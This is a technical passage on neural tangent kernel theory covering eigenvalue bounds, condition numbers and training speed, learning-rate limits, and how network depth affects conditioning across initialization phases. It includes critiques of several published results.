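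λ_min ≤ vᵀΘv = 2a²b²(1 − cos γ)/(a² + b²) ≤ a²b²γ²/(a² + b²),

because 1 − cos γ ≤ γ²/2. If both gradients have length a, the bound is a²γ²/2. One pair of inputs with nearly parallel gradients is enough to push the smallest eigenvalue of the whole matrix down to order γ², regardless of the other inputs.

For example, in a two-layer ReLU network with σ_w² = 2, no bias and inputs of squared length d, the diagonal entries of the kernel matrix are 4. For two inputs at a small angle ε, the off-diagonal entry is about 4 − 2ε/π, so the smaller eigenvalue of the pair's kernel matrix is about 2ε/π. This eigenvalue falls in proportion to ε rather than ε² because ReLU makes the angle between the gradients much wider than the angle between the inputs.

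Conversely, wide angles between all pairs do not guarantee a large smallest eigenvalue. In the example with the squared activation, the angles between model gradients have cosines 4/7 and 1/7, so every two gradients are at least 55° apart. But the four gradients are linearly dependent, so the matrix is singular. A lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue therefore has to account for every combination of inputs, not only pairs.

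### Lower bounds at infinite width

*Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* gives such a bound for deep ReLU networks without biases. The inputs are drawn independently from a distribution with mean zero, and their typical length is √d. The distribution must also have the Lipschitz concentration property, meaning that any function of the input with bounded slope strays far from its average about as rarely as a Gaussian variable does. Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere or hypercube satisfy this. With inner products divided by d, as in the kernel recursion above, the smallest eigenvalue is at least a positive constant and at most of order L. These bounds hold with probability approaching 1 as d grows, provided n grows no faster than some power of d.

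The proof first bounds the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix Θ using the covariance matrices K₁, …, K_L. By an inequality of Schur, the smallest eigenvalue of an entry-by-entry product of two positive semidefinite matrices is at least the smallest eigenvalue of one times the smallest diagonal entry of the other. The smallest eigenvalue of Θ is therefore at least the sum of the smallest eigenvalues of K₁, …, K_L. The Hermite expansion then bounds these eigenvalues from below by a multiple of the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries ρᵢⱼʳ, for a single even number r, where ρᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between inputs i and j.

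This matrix has ones on the diagonal. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, its smallest eigenvalue is at least 1 minus the largest row sum of the absolute off-diagonal entries. Raising the cosines to a high power shrinks these sums. For 60,000 random directions in 784 dimensions, the squared cosines in a row add up to about 77, which makes the bound useless. The fourth powers add up to only about 0.3. However, the resulting constant is small, because the squared Hermite coefficient of ReLU for r = 4 is 1/(48π), or about 0.007.

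*An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network* (2023) reviews a version of this step that does not assume random data. If the activation has infinitely many nonzero Hermite coefficients, one can choose r large enough that every |ρᵢⱼ|ʳ is below 1/(n − 1). This works for any inputs of equal length with no duplicates or opposite pairs, but the r needed may be so large that the resulting bound is tiny.

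For deeper networks, *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives an explicit lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, starting from its value after the first hidden layer. The kernel matrix Θ is the covariance matrix plus a positive semidefinite matrix, so a bound of this kind also applies to Θ. The bound can be zero when φ′ is an odd function, as for the squared activation, even if the matrix is invertible.

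### Lower bounds at finite width

The empirical NTK matrix of a network with P parameters is the product of an n-by-P matrix of gradients and its transpose, so its rank is at most P and it can be invertible only if P ≥ n. How close P can be to n depends on the assumptions about the network's layers and data.

A finite network's kernel matrix can be shown to be invertible by making the network wide enough that the matrix is close to its limit. Under the convergence rate that Arora and colleagues proved in 2019, this takes order n⁴ neurons in every hidden layer, though a rate published in 2021 may lower that to order n². *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* instead bounds the finite matrix directly, so one layer of order n neurons is enough, up to logarithmic factors. The result still needs the concentration assumption on the data, and the layers before the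 wide one must not be exponentially narrower than the others. With standard initializations, the lower and upper bounds agree up to a constant factor at fixed depth. In simulations of three-layer networks, averaged over 50 random trials, the smallest eigenvalue grew linearly with the input dimension, as predicted.

Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) reduced the number of neurons further in *Memorization and optimization in deep neural networks with minimum over-parameterization*. For smooth activations, they need only the product of the widths of the last two hidden layers to be of order n, up to logarithmic factors. About √n neurons per layer are therefore enough, which brings the number of parameters close to the minimum of n. Each layer may be at most a constant factor wider than the one before it. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024) point out in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of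 the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* that this forces the input dimension to be at least of order √n.

Both results therefore apply to data whose dimension grows with the number of examples. Karhadkar and colleagues removed this requirement, along with any assumption about the data's distribution. They consider inputs on the unit sphere in d ≥ 3 dimensions and call them δ-separated if each input is at least δ away from every other input and from that input's opposite. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the smallest eigenvalue is then at least of order δ²/d³ with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. A width of order nd³/δ² is sufficient for this bound. The smallest eigenvalue is also at most of order δ′, the distance between the two closest inputs, which agrees with the estimate 2ε/π above. If the closest inputs are δ apart and d is fixed, the two bounds differ by one power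 of δ.

The proof treats Σᵢ vᵢφ(u·xᵢ) as a function of a direction u on the sphere. The average squared value of this function is vᵀKv up to a constant factor. Decomposing the function into spherical harmonics, the analogue of sine and cosine waves on a sphere, gives a lower bound on vᵀKv. The proof treats the part of the kernel that comes from the first layer's weights the same way, with φ′ in place of φ.

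Among n inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, there are about n²/2 pairs, and each is closer than δ with probability of order δᵈ⁻¹, so the closest pair is about n^(−2/(d−1)) apart. The result then implies that the smallest eigenvalue lies between orders n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithmic factors. In three dimensions, these orders are n⁻² and n⁻¹. The eigenvalue stays roughly constant as n grows if and only if d increases at least in proportion to log n.

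Karhadkar and colleagues extend the lower bound to deeper networks whose layers do not widen towards the output, but the bound weakens to order δ⁴/d³ and the first layer needs a width of order nd³/δ⁴. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the smallest eigenvalue for two-layer ReLU networks with biases, again assuming separated data. It replaces each input x by (x, 1), rescaled to length 1. No two rescaled inputs are opposite each other, because their last coordinates are all positive. Two very long inputs in the same direction are still close together after rescaling, so adding biases can make the matrix invertible while leaving its smallest eigenvalue small.

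Banerjee and colleagues showed in 2023 that widths linear in n suffice for the bound to hold in deep networks with smooth activations. The most recent improvement, *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026), sharpens the estimate of the probability that the bound holds. It assumes bounded activations such as tanh, no biases and inputs of equal length. Its bound depends on λ₁, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first hidden layer's activations. For inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere, λ₁ is at least a constant with high probability if n grows polynomially with d.

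They need the stronger estimate to analyse gradient flow with added random noise, which moves the weights away from their starting values. For networks of fixed depth and equal hidden widths, they show that the empirical NTK matrix stays well-conditioned with high probability despite this movement. The expected loss then falls exponentially to a small value determined by the noise and the width. With standard output scaling and constant λ₁, their conditions require a width of at least order n², up to logarithmic factors, whereas linear width is enough for the bound at initialization.

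## The condition number as a measure of training speed

In the kernel regime, gradient descent eventually fits any labels if the kernel matrix is invertible, but it may need an impractical number of steps. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, limits the learning rate, and the smallest, λ_min, determines how fast the slowest part of the error shrinks. With a constant learning rate near that limit, the number of steps needed to fit the hardest labels is therefore proportional to the condition number κ = λ_max/λ_min.

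### The discrete update

For finite steps on the squared loss, the derivation of the training equation is the same as for gradient flow and gives

eₜ₊₁ = (I − ηΘ)eₜ,

where eₜ = fₜ − y is the list of training errors after t steps and I is the identity matrix. Each step therefore multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ is small, this is close to the factor e^(−ηλ) of gradient flow.

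Unlike gradient flow, finite steps can overshoot. If ηλ = 1, a single step removes the component entirely. If ηλ lies between 1 and 2, the component changes sign at every step but still shrinks. If ηλ is above 2, it grows without limit. Training converges from every starting point only if this product is below 2 for all eigenvalues, which requires

η < 2/λ_max.

At the learning rate 1/λ_max, the slowest component shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/κ per step. Reducing it to a fraction ε of its initial size takes

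t = ln(1/ε) / (−ln(1 − 1/κ)) ≈ κ ln(1/ε)

steps. A somewhat higher rate is better. As η increases, the component with the smallest eigenvalue shrinks faster, but the one with the largest starts to overshoot. The best fixed rate makes the two shrink equally fast, so that 1 − ηλ_min = ηλ_max − 1. This gives η = 2/(λ_max + λ_min) and a factor of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step. For large κ, it halves the number of steps. The theorem of Lee and colleagues on wide networks of finite width covers learning rates below this same value.

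In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) state the speed limit as a bound on the loss, which after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its initial value. In the kernel regime with the squared loss and η = 1/λ_max, the exponent can be 2t, because the loss is proportional to the square of the error.

### An example with two similar inputs

Suppose the kernel matrix for two training inputs has the rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). A two-layer ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases has this matrix, up to a factor of 4, for two inputs of equal length about 3° apart. The eigenvector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1.99 and corresponds to the average of the two labels. The eigenvector (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.01 and corresponds to their difference. The condition number is 1.99/0.01 = 199.

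| Learning rate | Factor per step for the average | Factor per step for the difference | Steps until both errors are at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.801 | 0.999 | about 4,603 |
| 1/λ_max ≈ 0.503 | 0 | 0.995 | about 914 |
| 1 (best fixed rate) | −0.99 | 0.99 | about 458 |
| 1.01 | −1.0099 | 0.9899 | never |

The best learning rate is close to the limit of 2/1.99 ≈ 1.005. At a learning rate of 1.01, the error in the average grows by about 1 percent per step and reaches 91 times its initial size after 458 steps.

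Adding more training inputs cannot improve the condition number, because it never lowers the largest eigenvalue or raises the smallest. Any training set that contains these two inputs therefore has a κ of at least 199. More generally, if two inputs have parameter gradients of equal length at an angle γ, then

κ ≥ (1 + cos γ)/(1 − cos γ),

which is about 4/γ² for small angles. Liu and Hui (2023), in *ReLU soothes the NTK condition number and accelerates optimization*, prove a bound of the same order for gradients whose lengths differ by at most a constant factor.

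### Why the ratio matters

The smallest eigenvalue alone does not determine the number of steps, because its size depends on the scale of the network's output. Multiplying the output by 10 multiplies every gradient by 10 and every eigenvalue of Θ by 100. In the two-input example, the smallest eigenvalue rises from 0.01 to 1 and the largest from 1.99 to 199. The learning rate must then be 100 times smaller, so each error component shrinks by the same factor per step as before.

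Some early convergence proofs greatly overestimated the training time. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) quotes one such theorem for a two-layer ReLU network that trains only its first layer on inputs of length 1. The theorem requires a learning rate η of at most order λ_min/n² and guarantees that each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ_min/2. At the largest allowed learning rate, reducing the loss to a fraction ε of its initial value therefore takes at most order (n²/λ_min²) ln(1/ε) steps. The diagonal entries of this network's kernel matrix are all ½, so its largest eigenvalue is at most n/2 and κ is at most n/(2λ_min). In the kernel regime, the number of steps is therefore at most of order (n/λ_min) ln(1/ε), which replaces the earlier factor n²/λ_min² with its square root.

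### Testing the maximum learning rate

Xiao and colleagues tested the learning-rate limit on fully connected networks of depth 10. They varied the weight variance to change λ_max and trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of the data. They set the learning rate to ρη_theory, where η_theory = 2/λ_max, and reported that, "as predicted", networks become untrainable when ρ exceeds 2.

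This differs from the derivation by a factor of two. With the paper's definition, training should fail when ρ exceeds 1. At ρ = 2 the learning rate is 4/λ_max, so each step would multiply the error along the top eigenvector by 1 − 4 = −3.

One possible explanation is that the experiment mistakenly defined η_theory as 1/λ_max, in which case ρ = 2 is exactly the derived limit. A different scaling of the loss could also change the threshold, but the most common alternative lowers it instead of raising it. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) uses a squared loss without the factor ½, which doubles every gradient. The error factor becomes 1 − 2ηλ, and the limit becomes 1/λ_max, or ρ = ½.

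The threshold could also be a real effect of finite width. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that finite networks can train at rates that make the infinite-width equations diverge. They solved a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, no nonlinearity, and a single training input x = 1 with label 0. Its kernel matrix is a single number λ, and its output f and λ change at each step according to

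fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/N) fₜ,

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/N)(ηλₜ − 4).

If N is infinite, λ stays constant and f diverges whenever ηλ is above 2. If N is finite and ηλ starts between 2 and 4, f grows at first while λ hardly changes. After about log N steps, f² is comparable to N, and λ falls substantially under the second equation. Once λ falls below 2/η, the error shrinks to zero. If ηλ starts above 4, λ grows instead and training diverges.

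Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. They observed it in a ReLU network with three hidden layers trained on MNIST and in a large convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For ReLU networks, the highest usable learning rate was about 12/λ_max, with λ_max measured at initialization. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) notes that the transition at 2/λ_max becomes sharper as the width increases.

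The reported threshold of ρ = 2 matches the upper limit of 4/λ_max in the solvable model. This may be a coincidence, because the limit depends strongly on the activation function and the solvable model has none. Xiao and colleagues describe the threshold as a prediction of the infinite-width theory, which fits better with an error in the definition. Either way, the experiment supports the claim that the highest usable learning rate is inversely proportional to λ_max, but leaves the constant uncertain. Their main experiments on trainability used 0.1η_theory, which is well below the limit under either explanation.

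### Labels that train quickly

The estimate κ ln(1/ε) applies to the slowest component, but that component may contain little of the initial error. In the two-input example, suppose the labels are 1 and 0.9 and both outputs start at 0. The average of the labels then accounts for 99.7 percent of the squared error. At the learning rate 1/λ_max, one step removes this part and reduces the loss to 0.3 percent of its initial value, even though κ is 199. With the labels 1 and −1, the same reduction takes about 580 steps.

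To predict the training time for particular labels, one needs the whole spectrum. If vᵢ are the eigenvectors of Θ, scaled to length 1, the loss after t steps is

½ Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ (vᵢᵀe₀)².

Arora and colleagues proved an approximate version of this formula for wide two-layer ReLU networks whose starting outputs are close to zero, so that e₀ is nearly −y. They then compared three sets of labels on two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10: the true labels, random labels, and the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The true labels lay much more along the top eigenvectors than the random labels did, and gradient descent fitted them faster. This explains why, as Zhang and colleagues observed in 2017, networks can fit random labels but take longer than with true ones.

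In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) measured this alignment across the rest of the spectrum. They trained two five-layer networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on CIFAR-10 and computed kernel matrices on batches of 100 images. Except at the top few eigenvalues, the squared label component (vᵢᵀy)² was roughly proportional to λᵢ², and the squared error component was roughly proportional to λᵢ. Both patterns persisted throughout training.

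Marreddy and Liu attribute the pattern in the labels to the fact that similar inputs usually have similar labels. If two inputs are a small angle θ apart, the smaller eigenvalue λ of their ReLU kernel matrix is of order θ. If their labels differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs, the squared label component along the corresponding eigenvector, (1, −1), is at most of order θ², or λ². For larger data sets that contain a close pair, Marreddy and Liu prove the same upper bound for at least one eigenvector. The theorem therefore only partly explains the regular pattern that experiments show over most of the spectrum.

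The initial error also includes the network's random starting outputs, which can account for the lower power of λ. The mean square of their component along vᵢ is vᵢᵀKvᵢ, where K is the covariance matrix of the starting outputs. Since Θ is K plus a positive semidefinite matrix, this mean square is at most vᵢᵀΘvᵢ = λᵢ. For small eigenvalues, a term of order λ is larger than a label term of order λ².

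If the squared error components are cλᵢ for some constant c, the loss after t steps is

(c/2) Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ λᵢ.

Small eigenvalues now contribute little to the loss from the start. Marreddy and Liu compared this formula with the loss measured while training a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The formula followed the measured loss closely, whereas the bound based on λ_min alone stayed almost flat.

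They also derive a step count for eigenvalues that fall off as a power law, λᵢ ≈ i^(−q) with q > 1. The condition number κ is then about n^q, and reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of min(ε^(−q/(q−1)), n^q) · ln(1/ε)/η steps. For q = 2 and 10,000 training inputs, κ is about 10⁸, but reaching a loss of 0.01 takes only on the order of 10⁴ steps, ignoring constants and the logarithm. In this case, the step count scales with the full κ only when the target loss is about 1/n or smaller.

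The theorem's convergence rate does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, but the required network width still does. For a network with L hidden layers, the width must grow at least as fast as λ_min^(−(6L+4)). The theorem also assumes the alignment of the initial error.

### When the worst case is typical

Alignment with the top eigenvectors helps only if enough eigenvectors have large eigenvalues to represent the labels. Suppose a training set has 1,000 inputs, and every pair is as similar as the two inputs above, so Θ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.99 everywhere else. The all-ones eigenvector has eigenvalue 990.01 and the other 999 eigenvalues are 0.01, so the condition number is 99,001.

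The single large eigenvalue helps only with learning the average label. If half the labels are 1 and half are −1, the average is zero, and the labels lie entirely along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. At the learning rate 1/λ_max, reducing the error to 1 percent then takes about 456,000 steps, whichever inputs have which label, so the worst case here is also the typical one.

Xiao and colleagues proposed κ as a measure of trainability for deep networks whose spectrum typically consists of one large eigenvalue and many similar ones, the bulk eigenvalues. They therefore approximate κ by λ_max/λ_bulk, where λ_bulk is a typical bulk eigenvalue. If depth makes this ratio very large, almost every difference between labels becomes slow to learn. If the eigenvalues instead spread over many orders of magnitude, κ gives the training time only for the hardest labels or for very small errors. Two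 networks with the same κ can then fit real labels at very different speeds.

The large eigenvalue appears whenever the kernel is positive on average, because the gradients for different inputs then have a part in common. Lyu and colleagues derive this for a two-layer ReLU network with random Gaussian inputs. They split the kernel matrix into a multiple of the matrix of the inputs' inner products, a diagonal matrix, and a rank-one matrix whose entries are proportional to the product of the two inputs' lengths. The rank-one matrix has an eigenvalue that grows in proportion to n. Among the MNIST eigenvalues that Jacot and colleagues reported, the largest is 42 times the second largest.

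Even when the labels have no component along the top eigenvector, its eigenvalue limits the learning rate. At learning rates above 2/λ_max, any error in that direction grows, including a tiny one from the random initial outputs or from rounding.

### Momentum and preconditioning

The dependence of training speed on κ comes from the training method as well as the kernel. If the learning rate can change between steps, the two-input example needs only two steps. A step at rate 1/1.99 removes the error in the average, and a step at rate 100 then removes the error in the difference. The second rate is far above the usual limit, but the error in the average, which would otherwise have grown, is already zero. However, real spectra have many different eigenvalues, and such large steps would take a finite network out of the kernel regime.

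Momentum is a more practical change. It adds to each step a fraction β of the previous one, so that an error component c along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ follows

cₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)cₜ − βcₜ₋₁.

Momentum, which adds β times the previous update to each new one, raises the limit on the learning rate η from 2/λ_max to 2(1 + β)/λ_max. With the best choice of η and β, each step eventually multiplies the errors by about (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), so the number of steps grows in proportion to √κ instead of κ. In the two-input example, the best values are η ≈ 1.75 and β ≈ 0.75. Both errors then fall below 1 percent after 67 steps, compared with about 458 without momentum, although the error in the average first grows to about five times its initial size. Lee and colleagues extended their equations for wide networks to training with momentum.

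Preconditioning can remove the dependence on κ. One can weight the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) by the entries of Θ⁻¹e instead of the errors e. The outputs then change by −ηΘΘ⁻¹e = −ηe, so every component of the error shrinks at the same rate, and in the kernel regime a single step with η = 1 fits all the labels. But each step requires solving a system of n linear equations with the matrix Θ. This takes a lot of computation for large data sets, and a large κ makes the solution sensitive to rounding errors.

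## How depth changes the condition number

As a fully connected network gets deeper, the condition number κ of its kernel matrix can grow without limit, fall to 1, or settle at a value proportional to the number of training inputs. The outcome depends on the weight and bias variances at initialization. Xiao and colleagues derived these three cases for infinitely wide networks.

### The kernel matrix of a very deep network

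If all inputs have the same length, every diagonal entry of the kernel matrix has the same value, a. In a very deep network, the off-diagonal entries also approach a common value, b, whatever the inputs are. The eigenvalues are then a + (n − 1)b for the all-ones list and a − b for lists that add up to zero. For positive b, this gives

κ = (a + (n − 1)b)/(a − b) = 1 + n·(b/a)/(1 − b/a).

The condition number κ depends on a and b only through their ratio b/a, which is the cosine of the angle between the model's gradients at two different inputs. If depth makes these gradients parallel, b/a tends to 1 and κ grows without limit, whereas if it makes them perpendicular, b/a tends to 0 and κ tends to 1.

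### The growth factor χ₁

Suppose two similar inputs give a neuron the weighted sums u and v, which have equal variance. In the next layer the bias cancels from the difference between the two weighted sums, and the mean square of this difference is

σ_w² E[(φ(u) − φ(v))²] ≈ σ_w² E[φ′(u)²] E[(u − v)²].

Each layer therefore multiplies a small squared distance by σ_w² E[φ′(u)²]. In deep layers the variance of u settles at a value q*, and the factor becomes

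χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²],

where z is a standard normal variable. The ordered phase has χ₁ below 1, the chaotic phase has χ₁ above 1, and the edge of chaos has χ₁ equal to 1. With an S-shaped activation such as tanh, larger weights raise χ₁. A larger bias variance lowers it, because it pushes neurons towards the flat ends of the curve.

The same factor appears in the recursion for the limiting kernel. Xiao and colleagues scale the inputs so that the variance is q* from the first layer on. Each diagonal entry then satisfies a_L = q* + χ₁a_{L−1}, so at depth L

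a = q*(1 + χ₁ + χ₁² + … + χ₁ᴸ⁻¹).

For two different inputs, let c_l be the correlation between their weighted sums in layer l, and let χ(c) be the value of σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] when u and v have correlation c. Then χ(1) = χ₁, and

b = q* Σ_l c_l χ(c_l) χ(c_{l+1}) … χ(c_{L−1}),

where l runs from 1 to L. The term for l is the contribution of the parameters in layer l. The function χ(c) is also the slope of the map that takes the correlation in one layer to the correlation in the next, so it controls how fast the correlations settle.

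The erf activation has closed-form expectations, so it is easy to compute an example of each phase. The three networks below all have q* = 1.

| | Ordered phase | Edge of chaos | Chaotic phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight variance σ_w² | 1 | 1.756 | 2 |
| Bias variance σ_b² | 0.535 | 0.184 | 0.071 |
| χ₁ | 0.569 | 1 | 1.139 |
| Diagonal entries at large depth L | tend to 2.32 | L | about 7.2 · 1.139ᴸ |
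| Off-diagonal entries at large depth L | tend to 2.32 | about L/3 | tend to 5.92 |
| Condition number | grows at least like 1/(L · 0.569ᴸ) | tends to (n + 2)/2 | tends to 1 |

### The ordered phase

When χ₁ is below 1, the correlation c_l between any two inputs tends to 1, and 1 − c_l shrinks in proportion to χ₁ˡ. Both a and b tend to q*/(1 − χ₁).

The gap between a and b closes slightly more slowly than χ₁ᴸ. At layer l, the imperfect correlation lowers the off-diagonal kernel by an amount of order χ₁ˡ. The remaining L − l layers multiply this by about χ₁ᴸ⁻ˡ, so each layer contributes an amount of order χ₁ᴸ to the final gap, and all L layers together give a gap of order Lχ₁ᴸ. The largest eigenvalue stays near nq*/(1 − χ₁), while the others are at most of order Lχ₁ᴸ, so κ grows at least like 1/(Lχ₁ᴸ).

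In the ordered example, increasing the depth from 20 to 30 multiplies this estimate by about 186. Xiao and colleagues express the limit on trainable depth as a scale ξ₁ = −1/ln χ₁, the number of layers over which χ₁ᴸ falls by a factor of e. This scale is 1.8 layers in the example but 99.5 layers when χ₁ = 0.99. An ordered network close to the edge of chaos can therefore be fairly deep before its conditioning becomes a problem.

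The gaps between entries still depend on the data after division by Lχ₁ᴸ, so some of the small eigenvalues may be much smaller than the typical one.

### The chaotic phase

When χ₁ is above 1, a correlation of 1 is unstable. The correlation between two different inputs instead settles at a value c* below 1, where χ(c*) is less than 1. The sum for b then converges to

b = q*c*/(1 − χ(c*)),

while a grows in proportion to χ₁ᴸ. After division by a, the kernel matrix tends to the identity matrix, and κ tends to 1. Changing the parameters to fit one training input hardly affects the outputs at the others, so the network can fit every label equally fast. This also makes it predict badly on new inputs.

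The depth this takes grows with the size of the data set, because κ − 1 is about nb/a. In the chaotic example above, κ for 1,000 dissimilar inputs falls to 2 only at about 50 layers. Similar inputs need more depth. Two inputs 3° apart start with a correlation of about 0.999, and the gap between their correlation and 1 grows by a factor of at most about 1.139 per layer, so the correlation takes more than 40 layers to approach c*.

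Large gradients restrict the learning rate, but they do not worsen the condition number if they are equally large at every input. At depth 50 with 20 inputs, the upper limit on the learning rate, 2/λ_max, is about 0.04 for the ordered example, 0.005 at the edge of chaos and 0.0004 for the chaotic example. As the depth L increases, this limit tends to a constant in the ordered phase, falls in proportion to 1/L at the edge of chaos, and falls exponentially in the chaotic phase.

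### The limits at the edge of chaos

When χ₁ = 1, all layers contribute equally to the diagonal entries, so a = q*L. Correlations between different inputs still tend to 1, but so slowly that the differences affect the kernel at every depth.

For a smooth activation, let d_l = 1 − c_l, and let k be the slope of χ(c) at c = 1. Expanding the correlation map around 1 gives

d_{l+1} ≈ d_l − (k/2)d_l²,

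and therefore d_l ≈ 2/(kl) for large l. The factor in the kernel recursion is then

χ(c_l) ≈ 1 − kd_l ≈ 1 − 2/l.

The constant k has cancelled. Multiplying these factors from layer l to layer L − 1 gives about (l/L)², so

b ≈ q* Σ_l (l/L)² ≈ q*L/3.

The ratio b/a therefore tends to 1/3 for every smooth activation with a positive q* and a positive, finite k. Tanh meets this condition only if the bias variance is positive, because without biases its critical point is σ_w² = 1, where q* is zero.

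ReLU has a corner at zero, which changes the exponent. Its critical initialization is σ_w² = 2 with no biases. If θ_l is the angle whose cosine is c_l, then χ(c_l) = 1 − θ_l/π, because the two inputs fall on opposite sides of the corner with probability θ_l/π. This lowers χ in proportion to the angle, whereas a smooth activation lowers it in proportion to the square of the angle. The angle follows

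θ_{l+1} ≈ θ_l − θ_l²/(3π),

so θ_l ≈ 3π/l and χ(c_l) ≈ 1 − 3/l. The product of the factors is now about (l/L)³, and the sum gives b ≈ q*L/4.

| | Smooth activations | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of b/a | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Model gradient angle | 70.5° | 75.5° |
| Limit of κ | (n + 2)/2 | (n + 3)/3 |
| κ for n = 20 | 11 | 7.67 |
| κ for n = 1,000 | 501 | 334.3 |

*The Curse of Depth in Kernel Regime* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau) gives the same ratios, 1/3 for tanh and 1/4 for ReLU. The ReLU formula counts n − 1 off-diagonal entries in each row. Using n by mistake would give (n + 4)/3, but the difference is at most 1/3 and has no practical effect on the estimated training time.

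At the edge of chaos, depth alone does not make a network untrainable, but κ still grows in proportion to the number of training inputs. With 1,000 inputs, labels that average to zero and a learning rate of 1/λ_max, reducing the error to 1 percent of its initial value takes about 2,305 steps for a smooth activation and 1,537 for ReLU.

Training only the last layer would be much slower. The covariance kernel's matrix K then replaces Θ, and its off-diagonal entries approach the diagonal ones as correlations tend to 1. The condition number of K grows in proportion to L for smooth activations and L² for ReLU. For a ReLU network of depth 100 and 20 perpendicular inputs, it is about 5,500, while that of Θ is about 8.5. Training the earlier layers as well keeps the condition number lower because the gradients with respect to their parameters remain far from parallel.

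### How ReLU networks approach the limit

Depth improves the conditioning for similar inputs but can worsen it for dissimilar ones. The table gives condition numbers for two data sets, one with 20 perpendicular inputs and the other with the two inputs about 3° apart whose kernel matrix had a condition number of 199 in a two-layer network. The values come from the exact ReLU recursion, with large-depth approximations where needed.

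| Depth L | b/a, perpendicular inputs | κ, 20 perpendicular inputs | b/a, inputs 3° apart | κ, two inputs 3° apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 4.8 | 0.99 | 199 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 10.2 | 0.93 | 26 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 8.5 | 0.58 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 7.8 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 7.67 | 0.25 | 1.67 |

For the perpendicular inputs, b/a rises above its limit, peaks at about 0.316 at depth 12 and then slowly declines. For the similar inputs, it falls throughout. The approximation θ_l ≈ 3π/l is accurate only when l is well above 3π divided by the initial angle, which is about 175 layers for the similar inputs. Real data sets often contain very similar inputs, so κ can be far above (n + 3)/3 at ordinary depths.

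Liu and Hui proved that in bias-free ReLU networks at critical initialization, κ for a pair of inputs falls with depth when the angle between them is small compared with 1/L. Their plots suggest that depth widens the model gradient angle whenever the inputs are less than about 60° apart. For inputs further apart, the model gradient angle stays above 60°, so depth never brings their gradients close to parallel.

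### Other proposed limits for ReLU

Liu and Hui also inferred a different limit from the plotted curves, suggesting that the gradients at different inputs become perpendicular at infinite depth, which would make κ tend to 1. However, their formula for the model gradient angle is the sum for b/a given above, which tends to 1/4. The abstract of *Better NTK Conditioning* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) instead states that in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth, a single fixed angle separates all the inputs in gradient space, however similar they were originally. This result fits the limit of 1/4.

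*Understanding the Role of Depth in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) claims the opposite. Its Theorem 2 states that the ReLU kernel, scaled to have ones on the diagonal, strictly increases to 1 with depth for every pair of inputs. If this were true, κ would grow without limit even at the edge of chaos.

They use a weight variance of 1 instead of 2, but this does not explain the disagreement. In a ReLU network without biases, changing the weight variance from 2 to σ_w² multiplies the whole kernel matrix by (σ_w²/2)ᴸ, which leaves b/a and κ unchanged.

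The recursion that St-Arnaud and colleagues derive for the scaled kernel in fact gives 1/4. With r_L for the value of b/a at depth L, it is

r_{L+1} = (Lχ(c_L)r_L + c_{L+1})/(L + 1).

At large depth, c_{L+1} is close to 1 and χ(c_L) is close to 1 − 3/L, so a steady value r must satisfy (L + 1)r = (L − 3)r + 1, which gives r = 1/4.

The error is in an approximation near the end of their proof. They take a network of depth L and add M more layers, with M much larger than L. Their lower bound on the kernel contains (1 − e^(−Mδ))/δ, where δ is a bound on how far χ falls below 1 in the added layers. They replace this expression with M, which is valid only if Mδ is small. But δ is about 3/L, so Mδ is large and the expression is close to 1/δ, or L/3. Dividing by the total depth gives a lower bound that tends to 0, which does not support a limit of 1.

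St-Arnaud and colleagues plotted the scaled kernel for depths 1 to 10 and noted that its off-diagonal values seemed to level off below 1. They attributed this to extremely slow convergence. Here the plot is better evidence than the theorem, because b/a does stay well below 1.

### The dispute over the chaotic phase

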